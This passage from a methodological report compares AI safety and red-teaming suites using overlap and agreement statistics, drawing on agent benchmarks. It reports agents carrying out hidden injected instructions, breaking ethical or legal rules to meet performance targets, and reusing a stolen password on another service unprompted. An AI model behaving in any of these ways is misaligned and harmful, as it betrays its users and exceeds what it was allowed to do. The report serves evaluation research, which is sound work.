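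The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on detail. The researchers varied the level of detail themselves. But whether instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five exercises they came from, so other features of those exercises could explain the difference. The main patterns still appeared when a stronger model wrote the instructions and made the attacks.

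Feffer and colleagues conclude that exercises with different instructions aren't comparable, but they measured success rates, not whether different instructions uncovered the same failures. Differences in scope are a clearer problem for measuring overlap. A team told to look for physical harm and a team told to look for psychological harm may both work thoroughly and share almost no findings, because their instructions gave them different sets of failures to look for.

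### What to fix before calculating an index

Anyone who chooses the matching rule after seeing the results can choose between 0.11 and 0.83. Before calculating an index, an auditor should therefore write down:

1. the version of the model, its settings and any tools it can use, which should be the same for both suites;
2. the threat model and the instructions to testers, including the behaviours that both suites looked for;
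3. the number of attempts per item, and how many must succeed to raise a flag;
4. the definition of harm, and the judge's version, prompt and cut-off, along with its error rates on a sample that people have labelled in each category;
5. what counts as one failure, when two failures match, and what happens to duplicates and partial matches.

If the testers saved every response, the auditor can correct some differences afterwards. One judge can rescore both suites, a second person can redo the matching, and the auditor can count only the first five attempts per item in a suite that used ten. Correcting differences in the instructions or model version requires new runs.

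## How much overlap would arise by chance, or between two runs of one suite?

An auditor who has settled the matching rule and counted 30 shared flags still needs to know whether 30 is a lot. Two suites that flagged behaviours at random would share some flags, and two runs of the same suite usually differ in some. An overlap score is easier to interpret when we can compare it with the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated runs.

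### Overlap expected by chance

Suppose suite A flags 40 behaviours and suite B flags 200 from the same pool of N, and their flags are statistically independent. B should then flag about 200/N of A's 40, giving an expected overlap of 8,000/N behaviours. In general, the expected overlap is |A| × |B| / N, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of behaviours that A and B flag.

If the pool holds 250 behaviours, the overlap expected by chance is 32, slightly more than the 30 that A and B share. B flags 75% of the behaviours that A flags, but it also flags 81% of those that A doesn't (170 of 210). If the pool holds 1,000 behaviours, the expected overlap is only 8, and B flags 18% of the behaviours that A doesn't flag, far below the 75% it flags among those that A does.

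The overlap indices can't tell these cases apart, because N doesn't appear in their formulas.

| Candidate pool | Expected overlap | Actual overlap | Jaccard index expected by chance | Actual Jaccard index | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 32 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

By chance alone, the expected containment of A in B is |B|/N, the share of the pool that B flags, and the expected containment of B in A is |A|/N. With a pool of 250, these are 0.80 and 0.16.

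The chance value of the Jaccard index in the table comes from a formula that Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved for independent flags:

expected Jaccard index = ab / (a + b − ab)

Here a and b are the probabilities that each suite flags a given behaviour. They suggest subtracting the chance value from the observed index, which gives −0.01 for the pool of 250 and 0.11 for the pool of 1,000. They also give two empty lists the chance value instead of 1, so two suites that flag nothing get no credit for agreeing.

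Ecologists used to compare the Jaccard index with a fixed value of 0.33. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* (Mainali, Bewick and colleagues, 2017) explains that this is the chance value only if each species lives at half of the sites. Few suites flag half of their pool. If two suites each flag 10%, the chance value is 0.05, so an index of 0.20 is about four times the chance value, though well below 0.33.

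*A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same Jaccard index, 0.6, can indicate a strong positive association between two common species in one case and a strong negative one in another. The paper also reanalyses plant records from 16 islands off Tuscany. The original study used the Jaccard index and found that plant communities were more stable on more isolated islands, contrary to the standard theory. Correcting for how common the species were reversed that result.

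The correction uses an odds ratio. With a pool of 1,000, the odds that B flags a behaviour are 30 to 10 if A flags it and 170 to 790 if A doesn't, a ratio of about 14. With a pool of 250, the ratio is only 0.7. The paper's index is essentially the logarithm of this ratio, so it is zero when the overlap is what chance would produce. It becomes infinite when one flag set contains the other, so the software has to cap it. That is awkward for a developer who wants to know whether B makes A redundant, because they are looking for complete containment.

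### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the most common measure of chance-corrected agreement. It counts a behaviour that neither suite flags as an agreement, and then removes the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With a pool of 1,000, A and B both flag 30 behaviours and both leave 790 unflagged, so they agree on 82% of the pool. A flags 4% of the pool and B flags 20%. If they flagged independently, they would both flag 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8% of it and both leave 0.96 × 0.80 = 76.8% unflagged, so they would agree on 77.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.776)/(1 − 0.776), or 0.20. Most of the 82% agreement comes from both suites flagging few behaviours. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, makes the same point about accuracy: two observers who are each right 95% of the time would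 agree 90.5% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

We can also write kappa in terms of the expected overlap:

kappa = (s − E) / (M − E)

In this version, s is the number of shared flags, E is the expected overlap and M is the average size of the two flag sets. The Dice coefficient is s/M, so kappa is the Dice coefficient with E subtracted from its numerator and denominator. For A and B with a pool of 1,000, kappa is (30 − 8)/(120 − 8), or 0.20 again.

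Kappa doesn't remove the effect of size. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that it can't be high when two classifiers have very different accuracies. The same limit applies to suites with very different flag rates. If B flagged everything that A flags, kappa would still be only (40 − 8)/(120 − 8), or 0.29. When the rates are equal, kappa is the share of verdicts that one suite would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it chose the rest at random.

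Kappa is zero whenever one suite gives every item the same verdict. *CAPRA* (2026), which tests an AI system that gives feedback on software designs, has an example in which one human reviewer passed nine of ten reports on a criterion and another passed all ten. They agreed 90% of the time, but kappa was 0. A suite that flags nothing will also have a kappa of 0 with any other suite, so auditors should report the raw counts as well.

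### An exact test

We can also calculate how often chance alone would produce an overlap of 30 or more. Keep A's 40 flags fixed and suppose that B is equally likely to flag any set of 200 behaviours from the pool. The number of shared flags then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k shared flags) = C(40, k) × C(N − 40, 200 − k) / C(N, 200)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of 30 or more shared flags, which gives 86% for a pool of 250 and less than one in a trillion for a pool of 1,000. In the smaller pool, 30 isn't remarkably low either, since chance would produce 30 or fewer shared flags about 25% of the time.

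An auditor can use the test without knowing the exact size of the pool. For A and B, the chance of sharing at least 30 flags falls below 5% once the pool exceeds about 330 behaviours, so the auditor only needs to know that the pool is larger than that.

The test assumes that every behaviour is equally easy to flag, which is rarely true. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 behaviours, but the model resists 700 of them too well for either suite to elicit. Both suites can then flag only the remaining 300. The expected overlap is about 27, and independent suites would share 30 or more about 15% of the time. A significant result with the full pool might therefore mean only that both suites found the model's weakest spots, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the suites work in similar ways.

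### When nobody knows the size of the pool

We can't calculate kappa directly for open-ended red-teaming, because the pool is undefined. The same problem arises when experts mark phrases in a text, because nobody can count the phrases they could have marked but didn't. *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) showed that kappa approaches the F1 score, which equals the Dice coefficient, as the number of items marked by neither expert grows.

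The formula (s − E)/(M − E) shows why. If the two flag sets stay the same while the pool grows, the expected overlap E shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches s/M. For A and B the limit is 0.25, and kappa is already 0.24 with a pool of 10,000. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, illustrates this with two raters who share 227 positive findings and have 31 and 50 of their own. Kappa is 0.675 if they share 192 negatives, and it rises towards 0.849 as that number increases.

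*Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, by Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), applies the idea to 84 children's full-body scans. Two radiologists reported 249 distinct lesions between them, and both found 173 of these. Nobody knows how many lesions a scan could have shown, but the number hardly affects kappa, which is 0.79 if each child has 17 places where a lesion could appear and 0.82 if each has 95 or an unlimited number.

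Uncorrected overlap scores are defensible when failures are rare, because two suites that each flag a tiny part of a huge pool would share almost nothing by chance. The same reasoning applies to the containments and the other Tversky indices, since their chance values also fall to zero as the pool grows.

The defence works only when the overlap expected by chance, |A| × |B| / N, is much smaller than the number of shared flags. It fails for many capability suites because their task lists are short and a strong model can solve most of the tasks. If two suites use the same 70 tasks and each flags 50 of them, the expected overlap is about 36, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.56. Coarse categories cause the same problem. Two suites that each flag six of Workerville's nine failure modes would share four on average by chance, for a Jaccard index of 0.5. Carpentier and colleagues advise against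 using their method when only a few findings are possible, and describe its result as an upper bound on chance-corrected agreement.

Red teams can also shrink a large pool in practice by starting with the same well-known jailbreaks. They are then choosing only from the failures those jailbreaks can cause, even though the model could fail in thousands of other ways. Some methods estimate how many failures nobody has found, but a rough check is often enough. Chance would fully explain the overlap between A and B if both suites were drawn from a pool of about 267 behaviours (40 × 200/30). The auditor can ask whether the teams realistically had many more behaviours than that to choose from.

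### Correcting for chance when comparing models

Researchers have a similar problem when they compare AI models instead of tests. They give two models the same test and want to know whether the models fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure for this, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. CAPA builds on error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each model got each question right.

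CAPA makes two changes. Two models agree only if they choose the same option, so different wrong answers count as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, where error consistency uses only the top choice. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. For questions with m options, the expected agreement is:

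a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa. Suppose two models each average 0.7 on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If they agree 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes by this measure.

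CAPA reduces to error consistency when there are two options and no probabilities, so it wouldn't add anything to kappa for ordinary flag sets. It might help when suites also record the type of failure, since two suites that fail an agent on the same task for opposite reasons would then count as disagreeing.

CAPA's chance baseline assumes that models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, but nearly all models are prone to certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by basing the baseline on how other models answer the same questions. The study tested 38 models on ten sets of benchmark questions and collected five answers per question from each model.

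Their score compares each of one model's answers with each of the other's. It divides the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. This is a Jaccard index for errors, with the extra condition that the errors match. The value expected by chance is Chung and colleagues' formula multiplied by how often two wrong answers from the other models match.

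For suites we can drop that last factor, because a flag has no "wrong option" to match. The corrected Jaccard index is then the observed index minus its chance value, divided by one minus the chance value. It is 0.11 for A and B with a pool of 1,000 and −0.01 with a pool of 250. If several other suites had covered the same pool, an auditor could estimate how easily suites in general flag each behaviour. That would help separate real similarity between A and B from a shared tendency to find the model's weakest spots.

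The two corrections for chance usually give similar rankings. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the rank correlation between CAPA and the new score was between 0.87 and 0.98. Tieman and Markou also measured how similarly the models write by testing how well a compression program could exploit similarities between the models' answers to open-ended prompts. The corrected score fell from 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Even the latter shared more errors than chance would predict, so two red-team suites that use different attacker models may still miss some of the same failures.

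### Two runs of the same suite

Even two suites that test for exactly the same failures won't normally score 1, because a model can respond differently each time. Suppose there are F failures, and each appears in a run with probability p, independently of the others and of earlier runs. One run flags about pF failures, and two runs share about p²F. The containment of one run in the other is therefore p. Together the runs flag about 2pF − p²F failures, so their Jaccard index is about:

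p / (2 − p)

If a second run of a suite repeats half of the first run's flags (p = 0.5), the containment is 0.5 and the Jaccard index is 0.33. At p = 0.9, the Jaccard index is 0.82. The second run has to repeat two thirds of the flags for the index to reach 0.5.

This is the chance formula with the same flag rate for both suites, but the pool here contains only real failures. Suites that agree no better than chance within such a pool may be finding the same kinds of failure, with each run catching a random subset. An auditor who sees a kappa near zero should therefore check what is in the pool before concluding that two suites measure different things.

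The rule for raising a flag has a large effect on p, even when the model and tasks stay the same. In the earlier example, a model solves the tasks on 30% of attempts and gets five attempts per run. If one success is enough for a flag, p is 0.83 and two runs have a Jaccard index of about 0.71. If a flag requires three successes, p is 0.16 and the index is about 0.09.

Failures also differ in how often they appear, which raises the overlap between runs. If half of the failures appear every time and the other half appear 10% of the time, the average rate is 0.55, and the formula gives an index of 0.38. The actual index would be about 0.85, because the reliable failures make up most of both lists. Running the suite twice and measuring the overlap is therefore safer than estimating it from an average rate.

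The auditor should run B twice to judge how much of A's flag set B could be expected to contain. If B finds 75% of A's flags and its second run repeats 75% of the flags from its first, B overlaps with A about as much as its own two runs overlap. B can also find a larger share of A's flags than it repeats of its own. If A flags only the easiest failures, B may find almost all of them in every run but miss many of its own harder ones in the second.

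There is little evidence on how repeatable safety evaluations are. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four older models 100 times each against one server with three deliberately vulnerable services. Earlier studies of AI hacking typically ran each model one to ten times. The table shows how often each model broke into all three services, and the Jaccard index that two runs of a suite would have if every failure appeared at that rate.

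| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Jaccard index between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0.39 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 0.14 |

Two runs of GPT-4o-mini would give different results 49% of the time, so one run predicts the next little better than a coin toss. Some behaviours that a safety suite might flag varied just as much between runs. The qwen model tried a password stolen from one service on another in 57% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, although nothing in the prompt suggested it.

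Some of the variation came from outside the models. An overloaded server at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, which accounts for all of its failures. GPT-4o-mini reached the limit of 25 steps in 23 runs. The test program also prompted models to move on when they got stuck, so they might have been less consistent without that help. A low overlap between two runs could come from the model, a server failure or the step limit, and the auditor has to read the logs to find out which.

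With few runs, we can estimate only roughly how much two runs of one suite should overlap. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which looks for corruption in simulated governments of AI agents, used 8 to 12 runs per setting. In one setting, GPT-5-mini failed one measure in 9 of 12 runs (75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 95%). The Jaccard index between two runs could then be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.90.

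### Sampling error

The containments are proportions, so we can calculate confidence intervals for them too. For 30 of A's 40 flags, the 95% Wilson interval, which works well with small samples, runs from about 0.60 to 0.86. For 30 of B's 200 flags, it runs from 0.11 to 0.21. Treating the Jaccard index as 30 successes out of 210 gives an interval of 0.10 to 0.20. Carpentier and colleagues convert such limits to the Dice scale, which here gives 0.19 to 0.33.

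These intervals apply when A's flags are a sample from a larger set of failures that A could have flagged, for example with more prompts of the same kind. If the auditor cares only about these 40 flags, B contains exactly 75% of them and there is no sampling error.

The intervals also assume that the flags are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose A's 40 flags come from eight types of attack with five variants each, and B catches all five variants of six types and none of the other two. There are then only eight independent observations, and the interval widens to about 0.41 to 0.93. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which randomly resamples the data many times, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. In the study of children's scans, the researchers resampled whole patients instead of single lesions, and an auditor could resample whole types of attack.

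Estimates of kappa are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. When they added intervals to published comparisons between vision models and people, many reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

Rankings of suites probably have the same problem. If another suite also raised 40 flags and shared 26 of them with B, its containment would be 0.65, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.78. We couldn't say with any confidence that A matches B better than that suite does. Halving the width of A's interval would take about 160 flags, four times as many as A has.

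## How far do existing safety evaluations agree?

Li and colleagues, whose low Kendall's W we mentioned earlier, published each model's unsafe rate on each benchmark, so we can compare how the benchmarks rank the models and which models each one flags.

### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

AgentHarm gives an AI agent harmful tasks and measures how many it carries out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target and checks whether the agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach it.

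Each model faced 50 tasks from AgentHarm, 50 attacks from InjecAgent and 50 attacks in each of AgentDojo's five simulated workspaces, though only five models finished the fifth workspace. On ODCV-Bench, each model had 78 to 80 usable runs, covering 40 scenarios in two versions each. Higher scores mean less safe behavior.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
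| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
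| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not finished | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo.

The four benchmarks agree no better than chance on how to rank the 11 models with complete data. Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), which means that random rankings would score at least this high 94% of the time. With four benchmarks, random rankings average 0.25 rather than zero, because W can't be negative. The rounded scores in the table give a W of 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, which is still below that average. Tie handling may explain the difference from the reported value, since ten of the 11 models tie on InjecAgent.

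AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench had the strongest relationship of any two benchmarks, and it was negative. Their Kendall's tau was −0.53, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The p-value of 0.016 isn't significant after correction for testing six pairs of benchmarks, which requires a value below about 0.008.

Li and colleagues warn against treating the scores as definitive. GPT-5.4's AgentHarm score of 0.04 is based on 50 tasks and has a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.13, which includes the scores of seven other models. GPT-5.4 also judged every model's AgentHarm results, including its own. ODCV-Bench avoids that problem by using four judges and excluding any judge from the same family as the model being scored.

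The AgentDojo scores may be inverted. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently carried out every injected instruction on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores of 1.00 to very capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones, and note that four of the five workspaces rank the models similarly. But they calculate attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score. If that score counts successful attacks instead of blocked ones, the AgentDojo ranking is reversed and its correlation with ODCV-Bench is +0.53. The workspaces would rank the models similarly either way, so their agreement doesn't show whether the scores are inverted.

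Twelve models is also a small sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. With seven models, the rank correlation between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, it was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

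### The same results as flag sets

Li and colleagues did not calculate overlap, so we derived the figures in this subsection from their published scores. The candidate pool is the 11 models with complete data. We count a model as flagged by a benchmark if its unsafe rate on that benchmark reaches a chosen cut-off.

| Cut-off | AgentHarm flags | AgentDojo flags | ODCV-Bench flags | Jaccard index, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | Jaccard index, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench |
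|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At a cut-off of 0.30, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench agree no more than expected by chance, even though their Jaccard index is 0.73. AgentDojo flags every model in the pool, so it necessarily flags all eight that ODCV-Bench flags. The overlap expected by chance is therefore also eight, and Cohen's kappa is 0. The two rankings are also largely opposed, with the order reversed in 40 of 49 pairs of models, excluding ties.

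At a threshold of 0.60, AgentDojo flags seven models and ODCV-Bench flags only Grok 4.20, which isn't one of the seven. The Jaccard index therefore falls to 0, even though the models' behaviour hasn't changed. This isn't strong evidence of disagreement, because a single flag placed at random would miss AgentDojo's seven models 36% of the time.

The cut-off also determines which benchmark looks closest to ODCV-Bench. The closest is AgentDojo at 0.30 and AgentHarm at 0.60, where AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench both flag only Grok 4.20. An auditor who chose the cut-off after seeing the scores could support either conclusion.

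A small change in a score close to the cut-off can shift the index substantially. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.30 on ODCV-Bench, and one fewer misaligned run would have removed it from the list and lowered the index at that cut-off from 0.73 to 0.64.

A shared cut-off doesn't mean the same thing on every benchmark. Following 30% of an attacker's hidden instructions isn't obviously as bad as breaking rules in 30% of runs under pressure. Flagging the same number of models on each benchmark avoids this problem. It also removes any asymmetry between the two directions, which arises only when the flagged sets differ in size. The five least safe models on AgentDojo and the five least safe on ODCV-Bench have only Gemini 3.1 Pro in common, for an index of 0.11. Chance would give about 2.3 shared models, so the low overlap is consistent with the negative rank correlation. The evidence is weak, though, because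 random sets of five would share at most one model about 18% of the time.

How a suite scores unclear answers can also move a model across a cut-off. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five suites on 26 small language models and found many answers that were neither harmful nor clear refusals, including some gibberish. Several suites score such answers 0.5, halfway between harmful and safe. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful, 50% are ambiguous and 30% are safe. Its unsafe rate is 20% if ambiguous answers count as safe, 45% if they count as half a failure and 70% if they count as failures. Shaik and colleagues found that reasonable choices of this kind substantially changed how the models ranked on the same answers.

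### Suites that flag everything or almost nothing

If a suite flags its whole pool, its Jaccard index with any other suite is the share of the pool that the other suite flags. Giving missed flags more weight than extra ones inflates the score further. With weights of 0.2 on extra flags and 0.8 on missed ones, AgentDojo scores 8/(8 + 0.2 × 3), or 0.93, against ODCV-Bench at a cut-off of 0.30.

Wang and colleagues found the same problem in R-Judge, which uses the F1 score as its main measure. The benchmark labels 52.7% of its 571 records unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and safe records that a model labels correctly. A model that always answers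 "unsafe" then scores 0.5, the same as guessing. An auditor can use balanced accuracy to compare suites only if the full pool of items is known, because it counts the items that neither suite flags.

At the other extreme, some suites flag few models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, report that 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of the prompts in Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues. If we flag every model with an unsafe rate of at least 5%, that benchmark flags ten of the 77. AIR-Bench 2024, which draws its risk categories from regulations and company policies, would flag all 82 models tested on it. If the two benchmarks flagged the same proportions of a shared set of models, their Jaccard index would be about 0.13. This low figure would reflect how hard the prompts are and would not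 show whether the benchmarks detect the same weaknesses.

Li and colleagues place InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same risk category, but InjecAgent flags none of the 11 models at any cut-off in the table, while AgentDojo flags most or all of them. This was with InjecAgent's stronger attack setting, which they used because the basic one produced almost no successful attacks on most models.

The shared category may be too coarse. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks on language models by target and technique into a grid of 24 cells. It finds no cells in common between InjecAgent, AgentDojo and HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests.

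### Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. It groups the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. It excludes four benchmarks on which models scored too similarly and four whose results depended heavily on answer format, which leaves 48.

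Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in much the same order. The capability benchmarks generally did, but correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias or the ability to recognise unsafe content varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The main results held for models released before and after October 2024.

Average scores can hide patterns in individual answers, so the researchers also compared benchmarks item by item. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the results and tried to predict them twice, once using a single ability estimate per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate estimate for each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, separate estimates shouldn't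 improve the predictions much.

They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Separate abilities raised it by these amounts on average:

| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
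| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are small, but they follow the same pattern as the rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept have less in common than benchmarks for the same capability. The largest gain is for refusal and over-refusal, as we should expect, because an over-refusal benchmark penalises models for refusing harmless requests.

Whether two benchmarks rank models similarly seems to depend more on how they score answers than on what they are meant to measure. Desai and colleagues ran a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks' rankings correlate. When they grouped benchmarks by whether they use a language model as judge, being in the same group had a coefficient of 0.53, against −0.06 for sharing a concept. When they used three formats instead (multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by a judge model),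 the coefficient was 0.28 for sharing a format and 0.14 for sharing a concept. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the formats are defined.

Benchmarks for social bias gave a similar result. The gender and race versions of the same benchmark ranked models more alike than gender tests from different benchmarks did, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

Some safety benchmarks agree closely. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Each correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Three underlying factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation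 in models' estimated abilities.

However, the three factors also line up with the scoring methods. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as judge, the two in the contextual harm group search for set phrases, and the two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of trained scoring model. The scoring method alone might explain why AdvBench, which tests refusal of harmful requests, was grouped with a health benchmark that also searches for phrases instead of with HarmBench. The negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard can't come from the scoring method alone, since the benchmarks on both sides use a language model as judge.

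### Poor measurement, or several kinds of safety?

Weak agreement could mean that some benchmarks measure their subject badly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one of them because its provider rejected the limit on answer length as too low, so every request failed. With a higher limit, it scored 81.4%. On another task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the scoring rule ignored the other 998, so the model scored 100%.

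Berriche and colleagues then reran the benchmarks with the same questions and a consistent procedure. On the computer security questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, the old and new rankings of ten models had a correlation of −0.47. A benchmark that ranks models so differently when the procedure changes can't be expected to agree with other benchmarks.

The alternative explanation is that safety is several different things. A model can refuse harmful requests reliably and still follow instructions hidden in an email, so benchmarks for these two risks could disagree and both be accurate. Spagliardi and colleagues call it "ill-posed" to validate safety benchmarks against one another, because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues likewise expected the benchmarks they compared to disagree, and say that disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. They did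 find agreement between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which both measure compliance with harmful requests. After adjusting for models' general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

Desai and colleagues accept that both explanations are possible and don't treat weak correlations as proof of poor construction. Correlations can't distinguish between the two, especially without a validated benchmark to compare the others with. The evidence on scoring methods suggests that poor measurement causes at least part of the disagreement, since a benchmark's choice of judge shouldn't affect which models are safest. For benchmarks that test different risks, such as AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, the second explanation is more plausible.

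Strong agreement can also be misleading. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. The study gave each model a capability score based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which developers have used to measure alignment with human preferences. This was higher than the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 0.68.

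Two safety suites whose scores both rise with capability will rank models similarly even if they test for unrelated failures. Desai and colleagues found, for example, that accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ includes questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, such as which of two people is strong, and a model can get these wrong through prejudice or just poor reasoning.

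Dangerous-capability suites are partly meant to track capability. In the cybersecurity benchmarks, a single dimension explained 95% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks. If two hacking suites rank models in the same order, an auditor may therefore learn only that stronger models do better on both.

### What rankings and overlap each show

Rank correlation needs no cut-off and uses the full range of scores. On Anthropic Red Team, a model with a safety score of 0.957 and one with 0.999 both pass at a cut-off of 5% unsafe responses, although the first gave about 43 unsafe responses in 1,000 and the second gave one. A ranking still places the second model above the first. Harsher attacks in one suite don't affect the correlation, as long as both suites put the models in the same order. Rank correlation is therefore a better guide for choosing between models, if enough models have been tested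 on both suites.

But a developer about to release a single model can't use it, because there is nothing to rank. As we saw earlier, it also can't show whether two suites find the same failures. The eight-benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows how much a score can leave out. In 41 pairs, the two models' abilities were so similar that a 40-item test couldn't tell them apart on any of the benchmarks. Yet the models in these pairs typically had different results on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are random variation between runs.

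Overlap can be calculated for a single model, and it shows which findings a developer would lose by dropping a suite. It also shows differences in score level that a ranking misses. InjecAgent gives ten of the 11 models the same score, so it can barely rank them, but a regulator would want to know that one injection benchmark flags no models at a cut-off of 0.30 and another flags all of them.

None of these studies counts how many of a model's specific failures two suites share. Desai and colleagues have released item-level results for their 53 models, so such a count is now possible, but someone would first have to match the items.

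## Can one suite serve as the reference for scoring another?

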